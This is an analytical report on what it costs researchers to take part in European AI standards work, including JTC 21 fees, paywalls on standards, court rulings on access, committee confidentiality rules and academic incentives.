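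The table applies this price to the Berlin nonprofit. It uses the earlier middle estimate of 216 hours for a standard that takes five years and adds eight hours for each plenary day. A participant in five standards might need seats on several German groups, so the last column uses DIN's fee for three to five seats. The hours exclude travel time.

| Five-year cost | One standard, no plenaries | One standard, two European plenaries a year | Five standards, two European plenaries and one overseas meeting a year |
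|---|---|---|---|
| DIN fees | €6,750 | €6,750 | €13,500 |
| Travel | €0 | €15,000 | €35,000 |
| Paid hours | €12,960 (216 hours) | €32,160 (536 hours) | €96,000 (1,600 hours) |
| Total | €19,710 | €53,910 | €144,500 |
| Paid hours as a share of the total | 66% | 60% | 66% |

Paid hours are the largest cost in all three cases. In the last case, they add up to one full working year over five years. Fees and travel together would cost more than paid hours only if an hour cost less than about €30 in the first and last cases, or €41 in the middle one. An experienced researcher in Germany costs more than that. At DIN's own hourly prices, paid hours would make up an even larger share of the total.

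Fees make up a larger share of the cost for people who participate less. They are about a third of the cost for someone who follows one standard remotely, but only 9% for someone who follows five and travels to the meetings. Five years of full-time work would cost €480,000, and the same €13,500 in fees would be less than 3% of the total. Waiving fees would therefore do more to bring in people who want to try standards work than to support those who already do a lot of it.

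The totals combine salary costs with fees and travel, but an accountant at a small nonprofit would treat them differently. The researcher's salary is usually in the budget already, so committee hours take time from other work, while fees and travel need new cash. A director might let a researcher spend four hours a month on a standard and still refuse an invoice for €1,350, especially if the organisation's grants do not allow that kind of spending. For someone who works on standards unpaid in the evenings, fees and travel are the only financial costs.

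The exemption removes only €6,750 or €13,500 from the professor's costs. The university still has to release up to 1,600 hours and pay up to €35,000 for travel. A funder who wanted to help both Berlin researchers could cover the nonprofit's fee for less than the price of one trip to Europe a year, but would have to spend several times as much on either person's time for them to follow more than one standard.

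## Paying to read the standards

A researcher can also try to influence a standard from outside the committee, by commenting on the draft or criticising the published text. This avoids seat fees and travel, but the researcher still needs the documents, and CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC sell most of the standards they publish.

The paywall covers published standards, so it mainly affects people outside the committees. CEN and CENELEC require their national members to give everyone on a national committee its working documents free of charge. Committee members should also get free copies of the normative references, which are the other standards a reader needs to apply the text. Some national bodies may not fully follow this rule. Only 63% of those in the High-Level Forum survey said they provided the references free, which SBS thought low given the requirement.

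### Why the standards bodies charge

DIN describes itself as a nonprofit that earns most of its money by selling standards, publications and services. Industry project funds, public funding and membership fees supply the rest. Most other national bodies are funded in a similar way. *CEN-CENELEC Guide 10* (2017) calls copyright a main source of income for most CEN and CENELEC members.

According to Lewis and colleagues, the standards bodies use the money to bring experts together and check the quality of the resulting standards. Harmonised standards are an important source of this income because they are usually in high demand.

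### The price of a reading list

A researcher who wants to comment on JTC 21's draft standard for AI risk management would probably also want three SC 42 standards: ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the terms.

A former counsellor to the head of the ITU writes in *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge*, a CircleID opinion piece against paywalls, that standards often cost more than five Swiss francs or euros a page. That price covers a copy for one user. At €5 a page, three 50-page standards would cost €750. The page price and page count are both rough, so the real bill could be a few hundred euros higher or lower. ISO and IEC give away some information technology standards, particularly vocabularies, so it is worth looking for a free copy of ISO/IEC 22989 before buying one. Getting that standard free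 would reduce the estimate to €500.

€750 is a small expense for a university or a funded nonprofit. It equals 12.5 hours of work at the €60 an hour assumed earlier, and the researcher could easily spend longer than that reading the documents and writing comments. A student or volunteer who pays personally may well give up at this point. The total can also grow, because the listed standards refer to others that must be bought too.

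Joining the committee can cost less than buying the documents. DIN charges €1,350 a year for one or two seats, the price of 270 pages at €5 each. A seat includes the working documents and should include the references. The Berlin professor is exempt from the fee, so she or he has little reason to buy anything the committee supplies. The Berlin nonprofit would have to weigh the yearly fee against a single purchase, and a seat would also bind its researcher to the committee's confidentiality rules.

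People outside the committees have a few free alternatives to buying standards. SBS reports that many national bodies, including those of Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Ireland, have reading rooms where visitors can read published standards. In Austria and Italy, some universities and chambers of commerce offer the same service. Among the national bodies surveyed, 72% put a free abstract of each standard on their websites and 65% put up an index, which often lists the other standards the document refers to. A researcher can use the index to estimate the total cost before buying anything.

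### Reading a draft during public enquiry

Outsiders can read the full draft of a European standard during its public enquiry. The draft may be free even though the standards it refers to are not.

Outsiders can get drafts more easily in some countries than in others. Only 54% of the national bodies that answered the High-Level Forum survey gave free access to drafts under development. SBS also cites a 2022 ETUC study in which just over half of national bodies gave full and free online access to drafts at the enquiry stage.

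CEN (2025) reports better access in its yearly report to the European Commission. It says that all its national members make draft national standards available to anyone who asks, and that 31 of them (91.2%) run an online platform for comments. Access may have improved since the survey, but CEN's figures and the survey's also measure different things, since a national body can run a comment platform and still charge for the text. CEN's members are also reporting on their own compliance with EU law.

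Access to draft standards varies by country. ETSI (2025), the European standards body for telecommunications, asked 38 national organisations how they give access to their drafts. BSI in the United Kingdom publishes all its drafts on a portal open to anyone interested, and AFNOR in France puts its national drafts online during the enquiry. Slovakia's standards body sends drafts free to non-members who request them, while Moldova's sends them only to members of its national committees, by email.

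These differences matter less for a European standard than for a national one, because every country holds its enquiry on the same text. A researcher whose national body charges for the draft can probably read it on BSI's portal instead and send comments to their own national body.

An enquiry lasts a few months at most. The one on EN 18286 ran at least nine weeks, and JTC 21 planned three months for its logging standard. A national body needs time to discuss the comments before it votes, so it may set an earlier deadline for the public. Once the enquiry closes, outsiders generally cannot see the committee's changes to the text until the standard is published and on sale.

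Some national bodies let outsiders defend their comments in person. In the High-Level Forum survey, 48% said they sometimes invited commenters to the mirror committee meeting on their comments. A researcher should ask for an invitation when sending comments, since it offers a few hours of access to the committee without a seat on it.

Many academics don't know that they can comment. Only a third of the academic respondents (about three of nine) had heard of an online platform for comments, compared with 58% of industry and 75% of consumer representatives. The true share may be lower, because only about half of all respondents who said they knew of a platform gave an address, and most of those addresses led elsewhere, such as to the national body's home page.

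### The *Public.Resource.Org* judgment

The law on access to published standards has changed more than the law on drafts. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards that supported EU rules on toy safety and chemicals. Their request relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU institutions, with exceptions that include one for commercial interests.

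The Commission refused to disclose the standards, citing the standards bodies' copyright and finding no overriding public interest in disclosure (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal, and the nonprofits appealed.

On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Public.Resource.Org* that the requested standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. It annulled the Commission's refusal to release the standards. The same reasoning should cover EN 18286, because that standard now gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

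The Court did not decide whether standards bodies hold copyright in harmonised standards, although the nonprofits had disputed this in their appeal. On the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC said in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that it did not call their copyright into question. After a further ruling, CEN and CENELEC (2026) described the Court's position more cautiously, writing that it "does not pronounce itself on the existence or not of copyright".

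Copyright affects what a researcher may do with a standard after getting access to it. The Swedish standards body, SIS, runs the *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards*, whose terms allow registered users to read the texts for their own information. Researchers can therefore check whether a standard requires a particular test, but they may not be allowed to publish an annotated copy or search many standards at once with software.

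The two nonprofits are still contesting this kind of restriction. They returned to the General Court because the Commission had not given them the documents in the format they requested, according to *Action brought on 13 November 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

An American federal appeals court addressed copyright more directly in 2023. It ruled that the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org could generally post standards that American law incorporates, because doing so was fair use. The ruling does not cover AI standards that no American law has incorporated.

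### The dispute over international standards

The 2024 case concerned European standards. On 27 September 2024 the Commission also decided to give access to ISO and IEC standards, in response to requests under the same regulation. ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul that decision.

In *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the applicants argue that the 2024 judgment was limited to harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international ones. They also say that the Commission failed to consult them, breached international trade agreements and took their intellectual property without fair compensation. They object that anyone in the world can make a request, including people to whom EU law does not apply.

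The General Court does not appear to have ruled by late 2026. ISO and IEC are challenging only the Commission's later decision, so a win for them would not overturn the 2024 judgment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since weakened their first argument. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted filter cigarettes withdrawn from sale, and an EU directive referred to ISO standards for measuring the cigarettes' emissions. *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court's press release on its judgment of 21 April, explains that the foundation must be able to read those standards free of charge. The foundation still lost on the main point because it did have access to the standards, and so could not rely on a different method of measurement.

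The Court therefore accepted that the public can have the same right of access to an international standard as to a European one. But it also held that the EU must bear the cost of providing that access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standard. This gives some support to ISO and IEC's demand for compensation.

The ruling's implications for the researcher's reading list are less clear. The tobacco directive itself required the ISO methods, whereas the AI Act does not require anyone to follow ISO/IEC 23894. A reference to that standard in a JTC 21 draft would not obviously make it part of EU law. If Europe adopted the text as a harmonised standard, the case for free access would be much stronger.

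Neither judgment does much to help researchers comment on a first edition, because the Court's reasoning depends on a standard's legal effects and a draft has none. By the time the public has a right to read the standard, the enquiry is over. Researchers can still use the published text to criticise the standard or prepare for the next edition.

### Could standards bodies manage without sales?

The standards bodies object to free access mainly on financial grounds. ISO and IEC told the General Court that disclosure would "seriously undermine" their commercial interests. They also argued that World Trade Organization members rely on them for tasks that nobody expects them to do for free. The nonprofits' lawyers also expected major consequences, predicting "a full reset of the European Standardisation System" in Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024).

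ETSI, a recognised European standards body, puts everything it publishes online for free and charges its members instead. According to CircleID, ETSI publishes more than 2,500 standards a year, while CEN and CENELEC together produce just over 1,500 new documents. These counts are a poor measure of effort because new versions of the same specification may inflate them, but ETSI can clearly keep producing standards without charging people to read them.

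It is harder to say whether DIN could do the same. Much of ETSI's work supports mobile networks, where manufacturers have a strong reason to pay for membership because they have to agree on common specifications for their products to work together. Large AI companies would probably pay to stay in JTC 21 as well. A committee on a less profitable subject might struggle, and DIN uses its income to support hundreds of subjects.

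Moving the cost from readers to members could also make things worse for independent participants. Even the four Annex III organisations each pay ETSI a reduced rate of €2,100 a year. If DIN doubled its seat fee to €2,700 to replace lost sales, the Berlin nonprofit would pay €6,750 more over five years, raising the cost of following one standard remotely from €19,710 to €26,460. It would save perhaps €750 on documents. The professor would keep the exemption and lose nothing. SBS (2024) similarly warned, the day after the judgment, that the ruling must not harm small firms' participation in standards work.

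Public money could replace the sales income without raising fees, and the 2026 judgment makes that more likely for standards to which EU law refers. The EU is revising its standardisation regulation and could use the revision to decide how to pay. Making drafts free in every country during public enquiry, along with the standards those drafts cite, would cost even less and help safety researchers most. People could then read the whole text while the committee can still change it, and the standards bodies could keep selling the finished versions to companies.

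## Confidentiality of drafts and meetings

Committee members can read drafts that outsiders see only at public enquiry, but they must accept limits on what they tell others about them. In JTC 21, members may not pass on committee documents or attribute remarks made in meetings, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish the list of members.

### What the rules cover

Under section 10.5 of the common rules for CEN and CENELEC's standards work, working documents "should not be made available" to anyone outside the bodies taking part in the work. The two organisations quoted this rule in an annex to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. The bodies taking part include the national standards bodies and, through them, the mirror committees. Standards writers normally use "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement, but a member would be unwise to rely on that distinction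 to defend leaking a draft. ETUC's newsletter describes all ongoing projects as "subject to confidentiality requirements" and refers readers who want details to their national body.

A code of conduct shown to participants at the start of every meeting governs how they may use remarks made there. They may use what they hear, but if a remark is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal the speaker's identity or employer without consent. A researcher could therefore write that one expert opposed mandatory testing, and could name the expert if he or she agreed. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted only the words about not revealing identity or affiliation, which makes the rule look like a ban on ever naming a fellow member. Some members read it that way. One nonprofit participant told the group, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

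The standards bodies' practice is to keep membership secret, but the code does not stop members from naming themselves, and many do so on LinkedIn. JTC 21's member list is on an online platform that requires a personal login. It shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. In meetings, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants hear only a name and a country. Members may therefore not know who pays the person arguing against them, and publishing the current list would not tell the public either.

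JTC 21 has become more open about its work than about its members. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, criticised the committee for publishing neither its membership nor a clear overview of its process. The committee now has a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of several dozen work items, which he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee. The committee still does not publish its members' names, although India's standards body lists its own SC 42 experts.

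Text, figures and other material that experts submit to SC 42 may be protected by copyright, according to the ISO and IEC copyright policy, which CEN and CENELEC also follow. American members also have to follow the procedures of their national committee, INCITS (2021), which have one section on distributing working group documents from ISO and JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, and another on access to documents in general. An American researcher should check both sections before forwarding an SC 42 draft, since permission to share an INCITS paper may not extend to an international one.

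### Sanctions

The two CEN-CENELEC provisions, as quoted to the Ombudsman, set no penalty. INCITS added a code of conduct in 2021, with a process for handling alleged violations.

A national body that nominates an expert can presumably withdraw the nomination, and a standards body could bring a copyright claim against someone who published a whole draft. After a smaller breach, it is more likely that other members would stop trusting the person, and they might then speak less openly around that person or give their proposals less consideration. A company with several experts on the committee could replace the one who broke the rules, but a nonprofit with one seat could lose all its influence. If no penalty is stated, careful people may also be stricter with themselves than the rules require, because they can't tell how much they are risking.

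### Why researchers lose more than company employees

The same confidentiality rules apply to a Microsoft engineer and a professor, but the engineer can do most of the job without breaking them. The employer wants to know what the standard will require and to influence it, and it can do both without publishing anything. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM in JTC 21. Colleagues on the same committee can discuss a draft in detail without showing it to an outsider.

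The specialists a professor would normally ask to check an argument usually work at other universities. If they are not on the committee, the professor cannot send them the draft. Committee work also produces little that the professor can publish, and academic careers depend on publication.

Nonprofits have to explain their work to funders and the public. A grant report can list the standards an expert worked on, the hours spent and the proposals the expert wrote. It cannot include the working draft before and after a change, which would be the best evidence that the expert had any effect. It also cannot name a company that blocked a proposal unless the company's representative consents. A company expert can give a manager a much fuller account in private, particularly if the manager is also a committee member.

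### Publishing a critique of a draft clause

Suppose a researcher in JTC 21 thinks a clause in a working draft lets companies set their own limits for acceptable risk without evidence, and wants to publish an article about the clause.

The rule forbids quoting the clause before the public enquiry, because that would share part of a working document outside the committee. It is less clear whether the rule forbids a close paraphrase. It restricts sharing documents rather than ideas, but a paraphrase that lets readers reconstruct the clause would defeat the rule's purpose. The researcher can safely write about why risk limits need evidence, what the AI Act requires and where published standards fall short, without mentioning the draft. The researcher can also send the full critique to the working group, where it may lead to changes in the text but won't count as a publication.

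A researcher who has developed a new test can both publish it and propose it to the committee. Experts assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN-CENELEC, but they may keep using their own material if this does not harm the exploitation of the joint text. An article explaining the test would probably meet that condition. A researcher who gives a journal all the rights to the text may have none left to assign to CEN-CENELEC, so the safest option is to keep the right to reuse it when signing the publishing agreement.

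Once the enquiry opens, the researcher can quote the clause. EU copyright law allows member states to permit quotation for criticism from works that are already lawfully public, which includes enquiry drafts but not working drafts. But an enquiry lasts a few months at most, and peer review often takes longer, so a preprint or blog post is more realistic than a journal article. After the enquiry, the working group's changes are confidential again, so the researcher may know that the committee has fixed the clause but be unable to tell readers.

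An outsider who has never seen the working draft can publish whatever they like about the enquiry text, subject to copyright. A committee seat can therefore be a disadvantage for someone who mainly wants to criticise a standard in public.

### Showing a draft to an outside specialist

A nonprofit expert on the committee reads a draft clause on testing neural networks and suspects that the required sample is too small. A statistician at another organisation could settle the question in an hour.

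The expert is not allowed to send the draft if the statistician's organisation takes no part in the work. A confidentiality agreement between the two would bind the statistician but would not give the expert permission to share the document. The expert can still ask the statistical question without sharing the draft, for example how many test cases are needed to detect an error rate of 1%. This works for a self-contained technical problem, but less well when the difficulty lies in the wording or in how several clauses fit together.

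To give that kind of help, the statistician needs a formal role in the process. The expert could ask the national body to admit the statistician to the mirror committee or invite them as a guest, and should check which documents a guest may read. In the United States, one INCITS fee covers any number of alternates, so a nonprofit could ask whether the statistician may join as one of its alternates. ETUC, as an Annex III organisation, already sends documents to trade unionists in its national networks. A safety nonprofit without that status should get a written answer from its national body before doing the same.

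Getting someone admitted to the committee for an hour's work is slow, and the committee may decide the clause before that person is admitted. A convenor could solve this by approving a named outside reader for a particular clause. Such a rule would help small organisations a lot, but large companies would gain little because they can already put several specialists on the committee.

### Using minutes as research data

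A scholar who studies how companies influence standards would want the minutes of JTC 21's working groups, ideally with each speaker's employer, but scholars outside the committee have no direct access to them. The legal route is to ask the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents regulation. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used it to request the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the second working group, which handles risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

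A scholar who is also a member can read the minutes, but has trouble using them in a paper. The ban on attribution does not cover what official minutes record, but the minutes are committee documents that the scholar cannot publish, so other researchers could not check the coding or repeat the analysis. A university ethics board may also want the members' consent, because they joined to write a standard, not to be research subjects. Before starting the study, a scholar should ask CEN-CENELEC for written permission to publish aggregate results.

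A scholar without permission to use confidential committee material can still interview willing members or compare the enquiry draft with the published standard. The comparison shows which clauses changed but not who asked for the changes. Interviews can help identify who did, but members who feel bound by confidentiality may refuse, and those who agree may remember having more influence than they had.

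### The case for confidentiality

Consensus depends on people giving way, which is easier when their original positions haven't been published. An engineer may concede in a meeting that their employer's current practice is too weak, but would be less likely to do so if a journalist could quote the remark the next day. Independent participants also benefit from confidentiality, since a postdoc can criticise a company's proposal without worrying that a future employer will read about it.

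These are good reasons not to attribute remarks, but a committee could still publish minutes that record the arguments and decisions without names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, goes much further. It publishes its drafts and keeps public archives of its mailing lists, where people argue under their own names, and it still produces standards. This does not prove that JTC 21 could do the same, because the IETF gives its standards away and they usually lack the legal presumption of conformity that makes each concession matter more.

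Confidentiality also stops outsiders from treating unfinished text as final. If drafts were public, a small firm might redesign a product around a requirement that the committee drops a month later. A date and a clear warning on each draft would prevent some of these mistakes, and drafts released for public enquiry already rely on them. But confidentiality also puts small firms outside the committee at a disadvantage, because competitors on the committee can start preparing for likely requirements earlier.

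The Commission relies mainly on copyright and commercial interests. It argues that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN-CENELEC. This is plausible for a late draft, which a company could use instead of buying the standard, but much less plausible for minutes or a list of members, which nobody buys. Data protection is a better reason for withholding names, but CEN-CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each employer without naming anyone if it first collected that information.

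The ban on attribution is the best justified of the three restrictions and burdens researchers least. The document rule is reasonable for early drafts but needs an exception for outside reviewers. Secrecy about employers is the hardest to defend, because even members then have difficulty telling whether support for a proposal comes from several organisations or one.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

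Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules for standards work similar to those the Commission already has for its own expert groups.

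Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She also noted that the Commission had earlier said data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the minutes.

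In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment therefore gives no right to drafts, contributions or minutes. It repeated that it had held no documents on JTC 21's membership or ongoing work when Corporate Europe Observatory asked. But it also wrote that five officials in its AI Office and a few colleagues elsewhere could open the committee's folders on the platform, so its position depends on a distinction between holding documents and being able to read them.

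The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to copying the rule, but a committee can require people to disclose an interest without excluding them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

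In a letter dated 30 April, Anjinho thanked the Commission for a detailed reply but wrote that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

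On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. Her request supports the complainant's general point, but she cannot force the Commission to act, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her jurisdiction. Members of JTC 21 remain bound by the existing rules unless CEN and CENELEC change them.

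EN 18286 was cited in autumn 2026, so a request for the minutes of the group that wrote it would now be a good test case. The Commission could still argue that minutes are not law and that releasing them would harm commercial interests, but it could no longer say that the standard was unfinished.

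## What universities and funders reward

Confidentiality is only one reason committee work does little for an academic career. The finished standard usually names no author and may come out years after a researcher's contribution. Nonprofit researchers depend less on publications, but their funders also want results, often before a standard is ready.

### Who gains from a better standard

Suppose a researcher persuades JTC 21 to require a stronger test for recruitment software. Job applicants across the EU benefit whether or not they helped to pay for the work, and protecting one applicant takes nothing away from another. Economists call this a public good. People tend to supply too little of a public good because they bear the whole cost of supplying it and get only a tiny part of the benefit. Standards bodies sell the text, but the experts who wrote it get none of the money.

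A company can keep more of the benefit. Following one standard remotely for five years would cost it roughly €20,000, about the same as the Berlin nonprofit. If a proposed requirement would force the company to spend, say, €500,000 on changing a product, sending an expert would pay for itself by making that requirement four percentage points less likely. A large provider could easily have more at stake. The expert's manager can also see what the company gained and reward the expert for it.

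If a paper takes 600 hours, a postdoc who drafts five standards during a two-year contract could write up to two fewer papers, which could decide whether they get another job. The postdoc may gain contacts and a better idea of what companies can test in practice, but a hiring panel at another university cannot easily judge either.

A tenured professor risks less by doing standards work because the job is secure, but has little to gain from it professionally. The work takes time away from research, grant applications and the supervision of doctoral students, who need publications of their own.

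Unlike a university, a nonprofit may exist to make AI safer, in which case a stronger test in a standard is the result it wants. But it has to persuade a funder that its expert helped bring the test about. A policy report is easier to show a funder because it carries the nonprofit's name and can come out within months.

### Academic credit

In the High-Level Forum survey, academics in some countries complained that universities attach little importance to standards work. SBS reported that academics often lack the motivation to spend time on a standard because it does not count as a credited publication. But in follow-up interviews, academics in the Netherlands said that evaluations of departments and universities there put a lot of weight on contributions to society and the practical use of research, so researchers can present standards work as an achievement and get recognition for it fairly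 easily.

Both accounts come from very few people, since academics were a small part of the survey and the workstream interviewed ten stakeholder representatives of all kinds. The Dutch academics who agreed to talk about standards may also be those who had managed to fit the work into their careers. Even so, the contrast suggests that universities could solve part of the problem themselves. European standards are as slow and anonymous for Dutch researchers as for anyone else, so the difference must come from how their employers evaluate them.

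Anonymity does more harm where evaluators rely on counting publications or citations. In the recitals to its 2023 code of practice on standards for researchers, the European Commission noted that standards, unlike patents and scientific publications, don't usually name their authors, which makes it harder to track their impact through citations. Standards written by consensus can still credit individuals. The Internet Engineering Task Force prints authors' names on its documents, which others can cite like papers.

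According to SBS, 70% of national standards bodies said a lack of technical knowledge or expertise keeps underrepresented groups away, but only 9% of stakeholders named this as an obstacle for themselves. The stakeholders who answered may have been unusually knowledgeable, which would explain some of the gap. But a national body that sees a lack of expertise as the problem will probably offer training, which does little for a professor who already knows the subject and gets no credit for sharing that knowledge.

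Survey respondents had suggested counting contributions to standards as publications, but the High-Level Forum's workstream did not address credit in its final proposals. SBS's *Recommendations on national inclusiveness* (2024) include teaching students about standards and giving direct national funding to experts and associations, but no change to how universities evaluate their staff.

### Whether standards work competes with publishing

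Researchers' low participation in standards committees long predates AI standards. An EU project called INTEREST analysed responses from more than 500 researchers in EU countries between 2004 and 2006. *Why researchers aren't standardizing* (2007), an article about the project, starts from the observation that very few researchers take an active part, and calls for a "standardization culture" at universities and research institutes.

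The most direct evidence on publishing comes from BAM, Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. In *Researchers’ participation in standardisation*, Zi and Blind (2015) ran regressions on data covering the publications, patents and standards work of more than 600 BAM researchers. Researchers who produced more high-quality scientific publications were less likely to take part in standards committees, while those who produced more technical and industry-oriented publications were more active in standards work. Patenting seemed to conflict with standards work in only a few versions of the analysis.

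Standards work therefore goes along with publishing technical papers but may compete with publishing in leading journals. The negative relationship could mean that committee meetings take time away from writing for those journals. It could also mean that researchers with more applied interests prefer both technical papers and standards, in which case leaving the committee would not lead them to write highly cited theory. A regression on existing staff cannot easily separate these explanations. A better test would follow the same people before and after they joined a committee and compare them with similar colleagues who never joined.

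Zi and Blind also found that researchers with higher academic qualifications were more likely to sit on committees. This makes it less plausible that institutes send the people they can most easily spare. If better-qualified researchers at BAM tend to have more secure jobs, the finding would also fit the difference between the professor and the postdoc.

Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018), in *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, analysed a later survey of 129 researchers at the same institute, BAM. They found that publishing was a baseline activity. Commercial motives drove patenting, whereas researchers took part in standards work mainly because they found it worthwhile in itself. Most barriers came from the activity itself or the system around it. Blind and colleagues discussed ways to build a more integrated incentive system that uses the links between standards work, publishing and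 patenting.

Intrinsic motivation is encouraging for funders because it suggests that some researchers would do standards work if somebody gave them the time. Credit may still matter, though. If standards work brings few career rewards, it will mostly attract people who enjoy it or believe in it, and researchers who need the rewards will have stayed away. The 129 respondents may also have been more interested in standards than their colleagues.

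BAM is also an unusual employer because testing materials is part of its job, so standards are closer to its staff's ordinary work than to a university computer scientist's. University researchers probably face a stronger conflict between committee work and publishing in journals than the BAM studies found. But AI safety research includes a lot of work on tests and benchmarks, which researchers can both publish and propose to a committee. Someone who designs such tests may give up less for committee work than someone who works on the mathematics of learning.

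Publishing and developing standards show no clear conflict in companies. Blind also worked on a study that combined survey data on firms' standards development with data on their patents and publications. About 26% of innovation-active firms did at least one of the three, and 22% of those (about 6% of all innovation-active firms) combined them. The researchers tested whether two activities together brought a firm more or less than the sum of each alone. Patenting was a substitute for both publishing and developing standards, but publishing and developing standards had no significant link. However, an academic has to find time for both tasks, which a company can assign to different employees.

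### The Commission's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on standardisation in the European Research Area*, adopted as a recommendation on 1 March 2023, is intended to change these incentives. Recommendations are not binding in EU law, so universities do not have to follow the code.

The Commission asks universities and research organisations to adopt a policy on standards and to encourage their researchers to join technical committees. It asks them to recognise this work in career development and to treat it as a valuable contribution when they assess research. It also wants them to train staff, develop indicators and prepare their technology transfer offices, which normally handle patents and start-ups, to help researchers join committees.

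The Commission advises participants in research projects to give standards tasks a budget, time and a responsible person. It warns them against "standards-washing", by which it means promising more in a proposal than the project can contribute. It also encourages standards bodies to assess how they could better track authorship and contributions.

The code has no section for funders. The Commission does suggest that national ministries support standards work when they negotiate performance contracts with universities, and that member states support researchers' participation through schemes such as StandICT. The performance contracts may be the most useful of these ideas, because they could tie a university's income to work it otherwise has little reason to reward. The code contains no guidance for private foundations that fund AI safety research on how long a grant should last or what should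 count as a result.

The Commission also wrote the code mainly for researchers who want to bring an invention to market. The code advises project partners to consider applying for a patent before starting standards work on a new technology, and to seek as much industry support as possible. A safety researcher may have nothing to patent and may want a requirement that industry opposes. The code lists safety among the reasons to include standards in a project, so a university could apply it to safety researchers' standards work. But a technology transfer office that measures success by products sold would probably overlook that work.

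The evidence of uptake is weak. The European Commission's survey on its four codes for putting research results to use, only one of which covers standards, closed in June 2025 with 336 responses. According to the Commission's *R&I stakeholders respond to Commission survey* (2025), 61% of respondents had used the codes or planned to, but 56% had never heard of them before the survey. Of those who had never heard of them, 48% said they planned to use them. This group accounts for about 27 of the 61 percentage points, and its members were stating an intention about codes they had just learned existed. The Commission then asked for real examples of use, with a deadline of 15 October 2025.

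A broader reform of research assessment could do more than the code. The Commission ties its advice on assessment to a European reform movement that became the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), whose members promise to rely less on publication counts. *CoARA by numbers* found that 450 of 3,439 European higher education institutions, or 13%, had signed by August 2025. The share was 27% among those that award doctorates and 52% among those in the Leiden Ranking, which covers research-intensive universities. Many AI safety researchers in European universities may therefore work for a signatory. But signing does not oblige a university to count standards work specifically, and these figures do not show how many signatories have changed their promotion rules.

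Newer evidence may come from the second European Standardisation Panel Survey, which was open until 28 February 2026. Its organisers planned to take the code into account, according to StandICT.eu, an initiative that supports European experts in digital standards.

### Grants that end before the standard does

Research projects struggle with timing even when they plan for standards from the start. *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice* (Radauer, Baronowski and colleagues, 2022) prepared the evidence for the European Commission's code. It used survey replies from 1,020 projects funded by Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, and examined 40 of them in detail. Many of the 40 reported struggling to fit exploratory research with the strict process of writing a standard, which takes much longer than a research project. The study chose these 40 as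 examples of good practice, so less experienced teams probably find the timing even harder.

A nonprofit funded by one- or two-year grants has even less time. Suppose it had received a two-year grant in May 2023, when the Commission requested the standard that became EN 18286. The grant would have ended in May 2025, five months before the working group agreed its draft, so the nonprofit's final report could not have cited any public text. A three-year grant would have lasted beyond the public enquiry, but only a four-year grant would have lasted until the Official Journal cited the standard in autumn 2026.

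The nonprofit could apply for one grant after another, but it would risk losing its funding each time. The table shows the chance that it stays funded throughout a five-year project if every renewal is independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance of five years' funding if 80% of renewals succeed | Chance if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 41% | 66% |
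| 2 years | 2 | 64% | 81% |
| 3 years | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 years | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The success rates are assumptions, and real renewal decisions are not independent. A funder that has renewed a grant twice will probably do so again, which would improve the odds for short grants. Still, a nonprofit with one-year grants could easily lose its expert halfway through a standard, even if its funder usually renews them. The nonprofit could lose its standing in the group after a gap of only a few months.

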